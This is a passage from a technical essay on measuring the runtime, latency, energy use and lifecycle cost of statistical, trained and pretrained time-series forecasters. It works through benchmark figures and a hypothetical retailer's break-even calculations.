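5. Report the median and the 95th percentile, which is the time that only 5% of requests exceed.
6. Repeat the measurement with larger and larger batches until throughput stops rising or memory runs out. Report the highest throughput and its batch size.

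Median and mean latency can both hide slow requests. If 95 requests take 20 milliseconds and five take 400, the median is 20 milliseconds and the mean is 39. Slow requests are more noticeable when one page needs many forecasts. If a page makes 20 forecast requests with independent latencies, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be slower than the 95th percentile.

A cold start, when the model must be loaded before it can forecast, can take far longer than a normal request. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) measured loading and forecasting times for several pretrained forecasters on 54 energy datasets. Datadog's largest Toto 2.0 model took a median of 15.8 seconds to load and 0.47 seconds per forecast. Chronos-2 took 0.19 seconds to load and 0.23 seconds per forecast. If a server unloads idle models to save money, the next user of that Toto model would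 wait about 16 seconds.

Software may also mislabel loading time as training time. AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a tutorial for a forecasting library from Amazon, shows a log with 12.48 seconds of "training runtime" for a zero-shot model, which the library doesn't train. During that time the library loads the model's weights, works out the frequency of the data and saves its own files. Anyone who copied the figure into a table would wrongly report a training time for the model.

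The timer needs to cover everything between the raw sales history and the finished forecast, including calculating features and converting the output back to units sold. A separate time for the network alone is useful to developers, but it is shorter than the time users wait for a forecast. For ETS and ARIMA, the experimenter must also state whether the time includes fitting, as Borchert and colleagues' latencies do.

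Sampling can matter even more. Some models draw many possible futures and calculate quantiles from them, while others predict the quantiles directly. Of the nine pretrained models in fev-bench, Toto, TabPFN-TS and Sundial draw samples. They took 22.3, 109.4 and 8.0 seconds per 100 series, while the other six took between 0.2 and 2.3 seconds. The models differ in other ways, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. Still, a comparison should at least report the number of samples.

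### When the timer leaves out tuning

An older study shows how much a reported runtime can leave out. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) compared ETS and ARIMA with ensembles of neural networks on 1,045 monthly series. They measured the time to train each method and forecast all the series. The table shows the symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value.

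| Method | Models | Minutes | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 1 | 34 | 11.17 |
| ARIMA | 1 | 44 | 11.98 |
| Median of ETS and ARIMA | 2 | 78 | 10.97 |
| Median of four kinds of network | 200 | 20,680 | 10.41 |

The network ensemble lowered the error by 5% but took more than 14 days instead of 78 minutes, about 265 times as long. Makridakis and colleagues found that about 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, with roughly a third of the computing time.

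The 14 days don't include the hyperparameter search, which a footnote lists separately as 3,193 hours for DeepAR, 3,077 for WaveNet, 512 for a feed-forward network and 507 for a transformer. The total is 7,289 hours, or 21 times the reported training and forecasting time. Makridakis and colleagues left the search out because its length depends on the experimental setup and the developers' experience, and so is not an inherent property of the method.

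That is a good reason to report the search separately, as they did, but not to ignore it. The 34 and 44 minutes for ETS and ARIMA include their automatic search for a model form, so the table includes tuning time for the statistical models but omits it for the tuned networks.

The study also reports arithmetic operations. By its count, the network ensemble used about 8,100 times as many operations as the statistical one, although its running time was only 265 times as long. The operation counts probably weren't measured independently of running time. For all four kinds of network, the reported count is about 34.5 times the running time in minutes, whereas for the statistical methods it is about 1.1 times. Makridakis and colleagues may have calculated the operations from the running time and the speed of each machine. If so, the larger ratio reflects how many operations the hardware could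 have performed in that time, even if much of it was idle.

These times no longer apply to anyone willing to use a pretrained forecaster. At its median speed on fev-bench, Chronos-2 would forecast 1,045 series in about eight seconds.

### What the runtimes in fev-bench measure

Shchur and colleagues report each model's median runtime per 100 series in fev-bench. It is 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2, 146.9 for the ensemble of statistical models and 828.8 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), a trained network. The TFT and Chronos-2 figures measure different things, so they don't show that TFT is a thousand times as slow.

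For a task with $N$ series and $W$ test windows, each with its own cut-off date, Shchur and colleagues add up the time for training and forecasting over all the windows. They then multiply the total by

$$\frac{100}{NW}.$$

They retrain TFT for every window. If one training run takes $F$ seconds and each forecast takes $c$ seconds, the total is $W(F + Nc)$, and the scaled runtime is

$$\frac{100F}{N} + 100c.$$

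Zero-shot models have no $F$ because the measurement leaves out pretraining. For statistical models, the fitting time is part of $c$, and the scaling works well. A trained network's scaled training time depends on how many series share each training run. Here is how one minute of training per window would appear on tasks of different sizes:

| Task | Series | Windows | Total training time | Scaled runtime |
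|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers, hourly | 2 | 20 | 20 minutes | 3,000 seconds |
| Texas electricity generation, hourly | 8 | 20 | 20 minutes | 750 seconds |
| Walmart sales, daily | 30,490 | 1 | 1 minute | 0.2 seconds |

Training on 30,490 series normally takes longer than training on two, but not 15,000 times longer. The median task in fev-bench has only eight series, so TFT's 828.8 seconds probably corresponds to little more than a minute of training per window. The retailer can't estimate the time for 100,000 products by multiplying 828.8 seconds by 1,000, which would give 230 hours for a network that it might train in a few hours.

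Retraining at every cut-off also raises the runtime. Training once for all 20 windows would reduce the training part to a twentieth. Either choice is valid, but the retailer needs a runtime that reflects its own retraining schedule.

Shchur and colleagues also ran the models on different machines. The pretrained models ran on one with an Nvidia A10G GPU, and the "statistical and global models" ran on one with 16 virtual CPU cores and no GPU. Networks such as TFT are global models, so they apparently trained without a GPU, which usually slows training considerably.

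"Series" also has an unusual meaning here, because one series can contain several measured quantities. Each of the two electricity-transformer series has seven, and one cloud-monitoring task consists of a single series with 100. A hundred series like that one would need 10,000 separate ARIMA fits. Most tasks have only one quantity per series, so this hardly affects the medians.

The seasonal naive forecast has a median runtime of 0.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the pretrained network TiRex. Seasonal naive only copies values from the previous season, which takes less arithmetic than any neural network, so most of its runtime must be software overhead, such as handling the data. Differences of a few tenths of a second between models therefore mean very little.

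The choice of tasks can also change which model is faster. On all 100 fev-bench tasks, ARIMA took 20.1 seconds and Toto 1.0 took 22.3. On the 20-task subset, ARIMA took 95.1 seconds and Toto took 44.1.

### Converting time to money

Converting runtimes to dollars puts the two machines on a common scale. The table scales up the median runtimes to one set of forecasts for the retailer's 100,000 products. It assumes $1.20 an hour for the GPU machine and $0.80 for the CPU machine, but actual prices depend on the region and the contract.

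| Model | Machine | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | GPU | 13 minutes | $0.27 |
| ETS | CPU | 58 minutes | $0.78 |
| ARIMA | CPU | 5.6 hours | $4.47 |
| Toto 1.0 | GPU | 6.2 hours | $7.43 |
| Statistical ensemble | CPU | 40.8 hours | $32.64 |
| TabPFN-TS | GPU | 30.4 hours | $36.47 |

TabPFN-TS finishes ten hours sooner than the statistical ensemble but costs more, because the GPU machine costs 50% more per hour. Chronos-2 is still the cheapest, although the ensemble takes 184 times as long to run and costs only 122 times as much.

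TFT's 828.8 seconds per 100 series would cost about $0.18, or $184 for 100,000 series. The $184 estimate fails for the same reason as the 230-hour estimate. Ten hours of training on the CPU machine would cost only $8.

The ETS and ARIMA figures are more reliable for the retailer because its 1,095 days of history are close to the 1,000 steps these models used in most long-series tasks. All the costs are small for a company with 100,000 products. If the retailer forecasts once a week, a 50-cent difference between ETS and Chronos-2 matters much less than a small difference in accuracy.

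### Nixtla's ensemble and Amazon's Chronos

In 2024, two groups that make forecasting software disagreed about whether statistical or pretrained models were faster. Nixtla's *A Statistical Ensemble of traditional methods is 10% more accurate* compared Amazon's original Chronos with an ensemble of ARIMA, ETS and two other statistical methods. Nixtla found the ensemble five times as fast on more than 50,000 series.

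Amazon bases its case on newer models. According to HKU SPACE's *Fast and accurate zero-shot forecasting with Chronos-Bolt and AutoGluon*, Chronos-Bolt Base is over 600 times as fast as the original Chronos Large. The speedup reflects both a new design and a smaller network, with 205 million parameters against about 710 million. In fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues later timed Chronos-Bolt at 0.3 seconds per 100 series and the same kind of statistical ensemble, running on Nixtla's own software, at 146.9 seconds, which makes the pretrained model about 490 times as fast.

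Both results can be correct, because the groups timed different models under different conditions. Nixtla ran its ensemble on a machine with 96 virtual cores and Chronos on one with a single A10G GPU. The ensemble fits each series separately, so the work divides easily between cores. On the 16 cores that Shchur and colleagues used, the ensemble would take up to six times as long, which would make it slightly slower than the original Chronos.

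The 96-core machine also costs more per hour than the GPU machine. At assumed prices of $3.70 and $1.60 an hour, the ensemble is five times faster but only about 2.2 times cheaper. That still supports Nixtla's conclusion about the original model.

Nixtla's published code shows other choices that affected the result. The program sent series to Chronos in batches of eight, a quarter of the default in Nixtla's own wrapper, so the overhead of each pass was spread over fewer series. Chronos also drew 20 samples per forecast. However, the timer started only after the model had loaded, which helped Chronos.

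The data also differed. Nixtla used yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which are mostly short and so quick for statistical models to fit, while much of fev-bench consists of daily or more frequent data with longer histories. Computation in Chronos grows with the number of series, as it does in ETS and ARIMA, but according to AutoGluon's documentation, the larger original models also need a GPU to run in a reasonable time. A retailer without one would have had a good reason to prefer the ensemble in 2024. Chronos-Bolt can also run on a CPU.

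### Costs in the FETS benchmark

Obermeier and colleagues report loading time, forecasting time, training time and memory use separately, which makes their results easier to use than a single runtime. The table shows medians over their energy datasets for forecasts one to three days ahead. Except where noted, the models use covariates such as weather forecasts.

| Model | Loading | One forecast | Training |
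|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, without covariates | 0.19 s | 0.23 s | None |
| Chronos-2 | 0.24 s | 0.47 s | None |
| TiRex-2 | 2.21 s | 0.69 s | None |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.30 s | 2.16 s | None |
| Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 0.23 s | 0.46 s | 1.3 min |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | Not measured | 1.13 s | 8.1 min |
| XGBoost, whole horizon at once | Not measured | 0.53 s | 19.5 min |
| Random forest | Not measured | 1.13 s | 37.9 min |

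Adding covariates doubled Chronos-2's forecasting time. The version of XGBoost that predicts the whole horizon at once takes half as long to forecast as the other version, but more than twice as long to train.

Obermeier and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have no computational drawbacks compared with tree-based ones. They also find that Chronos-2 is the most accurate, with a median error of 0.472 against 0.611 for XGBoost. Their compute measurements support the conclusion for a user who has a GPU, but three details weaken it.

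The training column doesn't separate the final fit from the hyperparameter search. XGBoost had 250 trials for each of three quantiles, while Chronos-2 was fine-tuned with fixed settings. The gap would be smaller if both models were tuned and might disappear if neither was.

The times for single forecasts were also measured on a busy server, where up to twelve zero-shot processes shared each GPU. In a smaller test on eight cores of a desktop processor, Chronos-2 took a median of 1.4 seconds and TiRex-2 took 1.1. Obermeier and colleagues report that these runs took six to nine times as long as identical runs on a GPU. The GPU runs must therefore have taken around 0.2 seconds or less, well below the 0.47 and 0.69 seconds in the table. Sharing the GPU probably accounts for much of the difference, though the smaller test used only the shortest horizon.

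XGBoost apparently forecast without a GPU, since the benchmark lists no GPU memory for it. Its time of 1.13 seconds is close to the desktop times of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, so the pretrained models' speed advantage seems to come largely from the GPU.

Whether Chronos-2 or TiRex-2 is faster also depends on the conditions. Chronos-2 was faster on the shared GPUs but slower on the desktop processor. Obermeier and colleagues add that TiRex-2 is reportedly much faster when models forecast in batches on fev-bench. An operator who needs one forecast every 15 minutes and a retailer who needs 100,000 every night could reasonably choose different models.

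Memory use varied even more than time. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 took a median of 2.2 GB of GPU memory but reached 49.7 GB on one dataset, almost the full capacity of the card. Someone with a 24 GB card could fine-tune the model on most of these datasets but run out of memory on another, so a report should include the maximum as well as the median.

### Energy

Energy is average power multiplied by time. A machine that draws 250 watts for one minute uses 250/60 = 4.2 watt-hours. If it would have drawn 100 watts while idle, the forecasts added 2.5 watt-hours. A report has to state which figure it gives, because the higher one suits a machine switched on for the job and the lower one a server that runs all day anyway.

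Experimenters can measure power with a meter between the machine and the wall socket, or estimate it with software. The meter measures the whole machine's power use, including fans and losses in the power supply. Software can report power separately for the processor and the graphics card, but it may have to estimate the use of parts it can't measure.

In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on their Accuracy and Energy Consumption*, Guibert, Pasquier and colleagues (2026) ran ten pretrained models zero-shot on measurements from a school and on Swiss weather data, with a look-back window of 512 steps and a horizon of 64. Chronos-Bolt consistently used little energy and had low latency. TimesFM was the most accurate on the weather data and also used little energy. Moirai-MoE used substantially more energy than other models with comparable errors.

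Moirai-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each part of the input. This design is meant to reduce arithmetic, so the model's high energy use is another sign that operation counts can be a poor guide to it. Guibert and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on the dataset, whereas energy use depended mainly on the model's architecture. Two data sources are too few to show that this holds generally, but if it does, energy rankings will transfer between datasets better than accuracy rankings.

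They also report energy per billion parameters. This helps compare architectures of different sizes but is a bad measure for choosing a model. A network with twice as many parameters that uses 50% more energy would use 25% less energy per parameter, although its user would pay for more electricity. Energy per 1,000 forecasts, at a stated horizon and look-back window, avoids this problem.

The energy an experiment uses, measured in watt-hours, doesn't depend on where or when it ran, unlike its monetary cost or carbon emissions. A search that uses 3 kilowatt-hours causes about 150 grams of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 2.1 kilograms on one that emits 700. Reporting the energy lets readers calculate the emissions for their own grid.

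### A reporting table for compute

Reporting each stage separately can avoid most of these problems. The table below does this for the retailer's 100,000 products and a 28-day horizon. ETS and the boosted trees run on a 16-core machine drawing 200 watts, and the networks run on a single-GPU machine drawing 300 watts. Both figures cover the whole machine, including idle power.

The forecasting times for ETS and the pretrained model are scaled-up medians from fev-bench, and the other entries are invented. "None" means that the stage does not occur, and "included" means that another column already covers it. Unknown values need their own label, because a blank cell would look like zero. A study should also describe its searches in enough detail for readers to judge their budgets. If users will request single forecasts, it should report the cold-start time, median and 95th-percentile latencies,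 peak memory and batch size beside the table.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Hyperparameter search | Fitting | Forecasting, per full run | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | None | Included in forecasting | Included in forecasting | 58 CPU-machine minutes, 194 Wh | Every run, included in forecasting |
| Gradient-boosted trees | None | 30 trials, 2 CPU-machine hours, 400 Wh | 4 CPU-machine minutes, 13 Wh | 2 CPU-machine minutes, 7 Wh | Weekly, 4 minutes and 13 Wh each time |
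| Trained network | None | 52 trials including the pilot, 10.4 GPU-hours, 3,120 Wh | 12 GPU-minutes, 60 Wh | 1 GPU-minute, 5 Wh | Weekly, 12 minutes and 60 Wh each time |
| Pretrained, zero-shot | By the developer, amount unknown | None by the user, developer's search unknown | None | 13 GPU-minutes, 67 Wh | None |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | By the developer, amount unknown | 6 trials, 3 GPU-hours, 900 Wh, developer's search unknown | 30 GPU-minutes, 150 Wh | 13 GPU-minutes, 67 Wh | Monthly, 30 minutes and 150 Wh each time |

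## When costly training and cheap forecasts suit deployment

Once a company has measured the computation for each stage separately, it can add up the total a forecaster will need over its whole period of use. A network may train for ten hours and then forecast a product in milliseconds. ETS needs no separate training, but most software refits it for every forecast. The network uses less computation overall only if the company makes enough forecasts between training runs.

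### Lifecycle cost and the break-even point

Lifecycle cost is the total of tuning, training and forecasting:

$$C = S + RF + Nc.$$

Here $S$ is the cost of tuning, $F$ the cost of one training run, $R$ the number of training runs, $N$ the number of forecasts and $c$ the cost of each forecast. For ETS, $S$ and $F$ are zero because $c$ already includes the cost of choosing a model form and fitting it.

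If network A competes with a method B that needs no training, their costs are equal after

$$N^* = \frac{S_A + RF_A}{c_B - c_A}$$

forecasts. If A's forecasts cost as much as B's or more, the network never recovers its training cost.

The number of training runs grows with time, so it is easier to judge retraining one interval at a time. A company that makes $n$ forecasts a day and retrains every $D$ days recovers the cost of each training if

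$$nD(c_B - c_A) > F_A.$$

Any saving beyond that goes towards the cost of tuning.

### The retailer's calculation

Suppose a retailer forecasts 100,000 products every night. ETS takes 0.5 seconds per forecast on one processor core, while a network takes 2 milliseconds per forecast on a GPU and needs 10 hours of training. These figures are invented, but the ETS time is close to the median in fev-bench.

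The network saves 0.498 seconds per forecast, so it makes up for its ten hours (36,000 seconds) of training after about 72,000 forecasts, which is fewer than it makes in one night.

The break-even point in money comes much later, because an hour on a GPU costs more than an hour on a CPU core. At $0.05 per CPU-hour and $1.20 per GPU-hour, an ETS forecast costs $0.0000069 and a network forecast $0.0000007. The savings cover the network's $12 training cost after 1.9 million forecasts, or 19 days, so the network saves money if it is retrained monthly but not if it is retrained weekly.

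The table gives the costs for 30 days, or three million forecasts, before any tuning. The pretrained forecaster runs at Chronos-2's median speed in fev-bench, and its cost excludes the developer's pretraining, which the retailer doesn't pay for directly.

| Forecaster | Training | Forecasting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, refitted for every forecast | None | $20.83 | $20.83 |
| Network, retrained weekly | $51.43 | $2.00 | $53.43 |
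| Network, retrained monthly | $12.00 | $2.00 | $14.00 |
| Network, retrained yearly | $0.99 | $2.00 | $2.99 |
| Pretrained, zero-shot | None | $8.00 | $8.00 |

With monthly retraining, the network saves $6.83 a month compared with ETS. A hyperparameter search of 50 full-length trials costs $600, so the retailer would need about 88 months to recover it. Few companies keep a network that long without changing its design and searching again. The search is therefore justified here only if the network is also more accurate or has lower latency.

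A trained network is even harder to justify against the pretrained forecaster. The network needs six million forecasts, or 60 days, to recover the cost of one training run. Even if it were retrained only once a year, it would take about ten years to recover the $600 spent on the search.

$S$ should also include staff time. At $100 an hour, six hours of an engineer's work cost as much as the whole search. Obermeier and colleagues note that building a specialised model is often not worth the effort for small energy installations, and they list lower development and maintenance effort among the main advantages of pretrained forecasters.

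### Speed and accuracy before pretrained forecasters

Borchert and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and accuracy in 2022, before pretrained forecasters were in common use. They compared 13 methods on 44 datasets. Seven of the methods were statistical or similarly simple, and six used deep learning. Nearly all the runs used the same kind of eight-core machine without a GPU, so the cost of forecasting was roughly proportional to the time it took.

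The table shows average forecasting times relative to seasonal naive. The accuracy ranks cover 25 entries (the 13 methods and 12 ensembles), and lower is better.

| Method | Relative time per forecast | Average accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1 | 19.9 |
| Simple feedforward network | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| DeepAR | 21.6 | 9.9 |
| Theta | 25.2 | 15.6 |
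| ETS | 1,183 | 15.5 |
| ARIMA | 31,100 | 13.9 |

TFT was more accurate than ETS on average and about 250 times as fast once trained, the same ratio as in the retailer's example. ARIMA's standard deviation across datasets was 77,869, so a few datasets dominate its average. Theta was almost as fast as DeepAR and ranked about the same as ETS, so statistical forecasting doesn't have to be slow.

These times exclude training. Borchert and colleagues trained each network for one to eight hours, depending on the size of the dataset, and would have used the full eight for a dataset as large as the retailer's. The 4,708 training runs took a total of 684 days of machine time and cost about $7,300.

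They also built ensembles with a limit on the time per forecast. To choose the members, they trained a small neural network on results from the other datasets to predict how accurate each model would be on a new one. They then added the models with the best predicted accuracy, up to ten, as long as the members' combined time stayed within the limit.

| Limit per forecast | Relative time | Average accuracy rank |
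|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2.3 | 13.8 |
| 5 ms | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 ms | 24.2 | 8.3 |
| 50 ms | 107.7 | 6.6 |
| 100 ms | 157.8 | 5.6 |
| None | 196.4 | 4.4 |

The ensemble limited to 10 milliseconds ranked only slightly above TFT alone but took five times as long. Relaxing the limit to 100 milliseconds improved the rank much more.

A limit on forecasting time does not limit training cost. If the retailer used an ensemble of ten networks that each cost $12 to train, every retraining would cost $120. The break-even point would then move from 19 days to more than six months, even if each forecast cost no more than a single network's. But the ensemble would take about ten times as long to produce a forecast, so each one would cost almost as much as an ETS forecast.

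### Statistical models that keep their fitted parameters

ETS and ARIMA were slow in the speed comparison largely because the benchmark's software refitted them for every forecast, which isn't necessary. Once the retailer has estimated the weight $\alpha$ in simple exponential smoothing, a new day of sales changes only the level. Updating the level takes two multiplications and an addition, far less computation than a forward pass through any network. The retailer could update it every night and re-estimate the parameters only occasionally.

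In *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024) tested update schedules ranging from a complete refit at every review to no updating, using large sets of monthly and daily series. Re-estimating some of the parameters while keeping the model's form gave similar or better accuracy with much less computation.

Katz measured the savings on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition, forecasting three months ahead. Choosing a new model form at every eighth review, and re-estimating only the parameters in between, raised the error by 0.06% and used 16.7% of the computing time. Keeping the first form throughout raised the error by 0.87% and used 6% of the time.

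If the same percentages applied to the retailer, they would transform the comparison with the network:

| How the retailer runs ETS | CPU-seconds per forecast | Network breaks even after |
|---|---|---|
| New form and parameters every night | 0.5 | 19 days |
| New form every eighth night, parameters every night | 0.084 | About 8 months |
| Same form, new parameters every night | 0.03 | Never |
| Same form and parameters, new level only | Far below 0.001 | Never |

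Two milliseconds on the GPU cost as much as 48 milliseconds on a processor core, so ETS is always cheaper if it takes less than 48 milliseconds on a core. The percentages may differ for the retailer, because Katz fitted every model to only 36 monthly observations. Keeping all the parameters fixed also goes further than the schedules Katz tested.

Users can also save computation by considering fewer model forms. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) tested reduced sets of ETS and ARIMA models on 50,045 series. Using smaller sets substantially reduced computation without harming accuracy, and sometimes made the forecasts more accurate.

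The objection is right about compute. A network can still be worth the compute it uses if it is more accurate than an efficiently run statistical model, but being faster than software that refits every model every night is weak evidence in its favor.

### How often to retrain a network

Retraining a network less often lowers its cost over its lifetime, provided its forecasts stay accurate. Zanotti tested this with ten global models, five of them neural networks, on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers. Each test covered a year.

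On the daily data, point forecast error hardly changed as retraining became less frequent. On the weekly data, periodic retraining was often slightly better than retraining every week. Even models trained once lost less than 5% in accuracy. CatBoost's errors were less stable than those of the other models.

Quantile forecasts lost more accuracy than point forecasts when models were retrained less often. On the daily data, their error rose steadily with the time between trainings, but by no more than about 6%, and the difference was not statistically significant for gaps of up to a month or two. A retailer that uses quantiles to set safety stock therefore has more reason to retrain often than one that uses only point forecasts.

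Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. For neural networks on the daily data, though, the reduction levelled off at about 50%, no matter how rarely Zanotti retrained them.

The lifecycle formula suggests why. Computing time includes forecasting, and Zanotti's models made new forecasts every day. Let $P$ be the time for a year's forecasts and $F$ the time for one training. Weekly retraining takes $52F + P$ a year, and training once takes $F + P$. If training once halves the total, $P = 50F$, so a year of forecasts took about as long as 50 trainings. In the retailer's example, a year of forecasts costs only about as much as two trainings.

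Zanotti's networks therefore took little compute to train compared with the compute they used to forecast, contrary to what people usually assume about deep learning. A company needs to measure both $F$ and $P$ before assuming that less frequent retraining will save much.

Zanotti also converted the computing times to money, at $3.50 per hour, for a retailer of about Walmart's size with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, or a billion series. On daily data, the average cost fell from about $750,000 with weekly retraining to about $250,000 with a single training. For 100,000 series, the proportional saving would be about $50.

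These results come from two retail datasets with fairly stable demand. After a sudden change, such as a new competitor or a pandemic, a network that has not been retrained could become much less accurate than one trained on recent data. Zanotti suggests monitoring errors and retraining when they pass a threshold.

Katz gives a rule for setting such a threshold, originally for choosing a new model form. With $q$ the probability that the current model is inadequate, $K$ the number of future periods affected, $b$ the avoidable loss in each period and $r$ the cost of replacing the model, the company should act if

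$$qKb > r.$$

If a retailer estimates a 10% chance that it will lose $20 a day for the next 30 days unless it retrains its model, its expected loss from not retraining is $60. That justifies spending $12 on retraining.

Monitoring does not always beat a fixed schedule. In Katz's three-month forecasts, the best policy based on monitoring for a better-scoring form had an error 0.21% above that of a full search at every review. Choosing a new form every six reviews gave an error only 0.04% higher and took slightly less computing time. In the 18-month forecasts, one monitoring policy beat a comparable fixed schedule by 0.4%.

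Frequent updating can also make successive forecasts for the same date fluctuate, which disrupts ordering and staffing. When Katz kept one exponential smoothing form throughout, the forecasts changed about 8% less from one review to the next. According to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), few researchers had directly studied whether global models also stay stable with less retraining.

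### Portfolios of small pretrained models

A pretrained forecaster spares the user from training a model, but a large one can need more compute for each forecast. To reduce this, Kayaalp, Türkmen and colleagues replaced one large model with a collection of small ones, each specialised in a particular kind of data (*Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, 2025, ICLR 2026).

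They first trained a general model for 200,000 steps, using the Chronos-Bolt design with 1 to 9 million parameters. They then trained specialist copies of it for another 1,000 steps each on part of the data, such as only hourly or only daily series. Each specialist added 0.5% to the training time.

To use the portfolio, a company runs every model on a recent validation period. It can then keep the most accurate model or combine several with weights chosen on that period.

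On one of Amazon's benchmarks, selecting from a portfolio of 4-million-parameter models gave accuracy close to that of much larger models, including Chronos-Bolt Base (205 million parameters) and TimesFM 2.0 (500 million). These larger models predate the current benchmark leaders, so the result doesn't show that a small portfolio could match Timestral or TimesFM-3.

The table compares ways of using the 4-million-parameter models. It gives MASE relative to a single general model with 1 million parameters.

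| Method | Relative MASE |
|---|---|
| One general model | 0.962 |
| Best of several general models | 0.935 |
| Best specialist by subject area | 0.933 |
| Best specialist by data frequency | 0.887 |
| Weighted ensemble of frequency specialists | 0.878 |

Selecting a frequency specialist lowered the error by about 8% compared with the single general model. An ensemble lowered it by only another 1% but required running several models for every forecast, and Kayaalp and colleagues doubt that the gain justifies the extra computation. Plain averaging did much worse than either because it gave specialists in the wrong kind of data as much weight as the others.

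They also compared the portfolio with fine-tuning a general model for 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning was accurate but needed nearly ten times as much computation as running a model without fine-tuning, and the portfolio fell in between. These totals include the computation for adapting or selecting the model but only one forecast per series. A retailer that forecasts every night would spread the fine-tuning or model selection over hundreds of forecasts, so the difference per forecast would shrink.

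Choosing a model takes the retailer little computation. Testing all eight models on one validation month takes about as much as eight nightly runs, and afterwards only the chosen model has to run. Because the retailer's data are daily, it could start with the daily specialist and skip most of the tests.

### Break-even in data

Jerome and Simon use "break-even" in a different sense. Their break-even point is the smallest number of training observations with which a classical method is at least as accurate as the best zero-shot pretrained forecaster:

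$$n^* = \min\{n : \mathrm{Error}_{\text{classical}}(n) \le \mathrm{Error}_{\text{zero-shot}}\}.$$

Break-even in accuracy depends on how much history a user has, whereas break-even in cost depends on how many forecasts the user will make. A shop that opened two months ago may have far too little history to break even in accuracy, however many forecasts it needs. A grid operator with ten years of data on one series may have passed that point long ago, but at one forecast every 15 minutes it would need 54 years to recover even the $12 training cost in the retailer's example.

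Jerome and Simon compared six pretrained models with seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost on 30 datasets. The pretrained models led on 16 datasets at every amount of training data. On six others, a classical method caught up when given at most 5% of the training data, and on the remaining eight it took 20% or more. On two of those eight, the pretrained models led again when all the data was used.

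Fine-tuning with LoRA improved accuracy little. With all the training data, the median improvement was 0.6%. Fine-tuning lowered the error by more than 5% on three datasets and raised it by more than 5% on 11, including a 52% increase on one short weekly series. Jerome and Simon used one fixed recipe of at most 300 steps, so a better-tuned recipe might improve accuracy more.

The baselines were weak, so the count of 16 probably overstates the pretrained models' lead. Jerome and Simon acknowledge that they did not tune the classical methods and that XGBoost used undifferenced data, which makes it hard for XGBoost to follow a trend.

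They also limited the seasonal cycle of ETS and ARIMA to 24 steps. Two of the 16 datasets where pretrained models always led contain 15-minute data, in which a day has 96 steps, so neither ETS nor ARIMA could represent the daily cycle. Neither could represent the yearly cycle in another of the 16, which contains weekly influenza cases.

The cap of 200 training observations for ETS and ARIMA also affects the break-even points, because data beyond the cap could not change these models. The reported break-even point for the wind farm data is 6,324 observations, but that is the smallest amount tested, and ARIMA used only 200 of them.

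Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a zero-shot model if there are fewer than 700 training observations and the series has a noticeable seasonal cycle. Ten datasets met both conditions. With less than 20% of the training data, the classical methods lost on four of these and had too few observations to run on the other six. With all the data, they won on four of the ten.

For other series, they suggest a pilot that compares zero-shot models with classical methods trained on 5% to 10% of the data. A company that already has the full history has little reason to train the classical methods on only part of it, since the classical experiments on all 30 datasets took about an hour on one workstation's processor.

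The study doesn't settle the retailer's choice, because Jerome and Simon averaged each large collection into a single series and did not train any global network from scratch. The retailer's network would learn from 100,000 products at once, so even a product with two months of sales could benefit from patterns in the others.

### Nightly batches, live requests and small devices

For a nightly batch, total cost matters more than the time for any one forecast. ETS would finish the retailer's 100,000 products in 52 minutes on 16 cores, and the network would take a little over three minutes on one GPU. Both are fast enough if the orders go out at six in the morning.

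Pretrained models can also save preparation work in this setting. *Benchmarking Time Series Forecasting Models* (2025) tested models that forecast hourly sales two weeks ahead at thousands of German restaurants. Combinations of machine learning models did well, and the pretrained models Chronos and TimesFM were competitive while needing very little work on input features.

Costly training pays off fastest when forecasts are very frequent. Suppose a cloud company forecasts the load on 100,000 servers every minute. Refitting ETS each time would occupy 833 processor cores and cost $1,000 a day. The network would need four GPUs, which cost about $115 a day, so the savings would cover its $12 training cost in about 20 minutes. Keeping the ETS parameters fixed would again remove most of the cost difference.

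To answer live requests, the company has to pay for a server even when nobody is using it. At the retailer's prices, keeping a GPU ready for 30 days costs $864, while one processor core costs $36. The same $864 would rent 24 cores, which can make 48 ETS forecasts per second. Running the network on the GPU makes sense only if demand stays above that level, or if users cannot wait the half second that an ETS forecast takes.

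A single request may take much longer than two milliseconds if that figure is an average over a large batch, as Borchert and colleagues' times are.

The company can often avoid the problem by making forecasts overnight and storing them, so that a web page only has to look up a number. Live forecasting is necessary when a request contains new information, for example when a manager asks how a 10% price cut would affect sales. In that case, the company can set a maximum latency and choose the most accurate model that meets it.

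Small devices, such as heating controllers without an internet connection, have little memory and power. A manufacturer can train a network on its own computers and install the trained parameters on every device. If it sells 10,000 controllers, a $12 training run costs about a tenth of a cent per controller.

At four bytes per parameter, a 205-million-parameter model needs 820 MB of memory and a 4-million-parameter specialist needs 16 MB. ETS for daily data with a weekly cycle needs to store about a dozen numbers. On the smallest devices, ETS with stored parameters may be the only one of the three that fits.

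### What a gain in accuracy is worth

A more expensive forecaster is worth choosing if the errors it avoids would cost more than the extra computation. Petropoulos and colleagues describe this as balancing the cost of forecast errors against the cost of producing forecasts.

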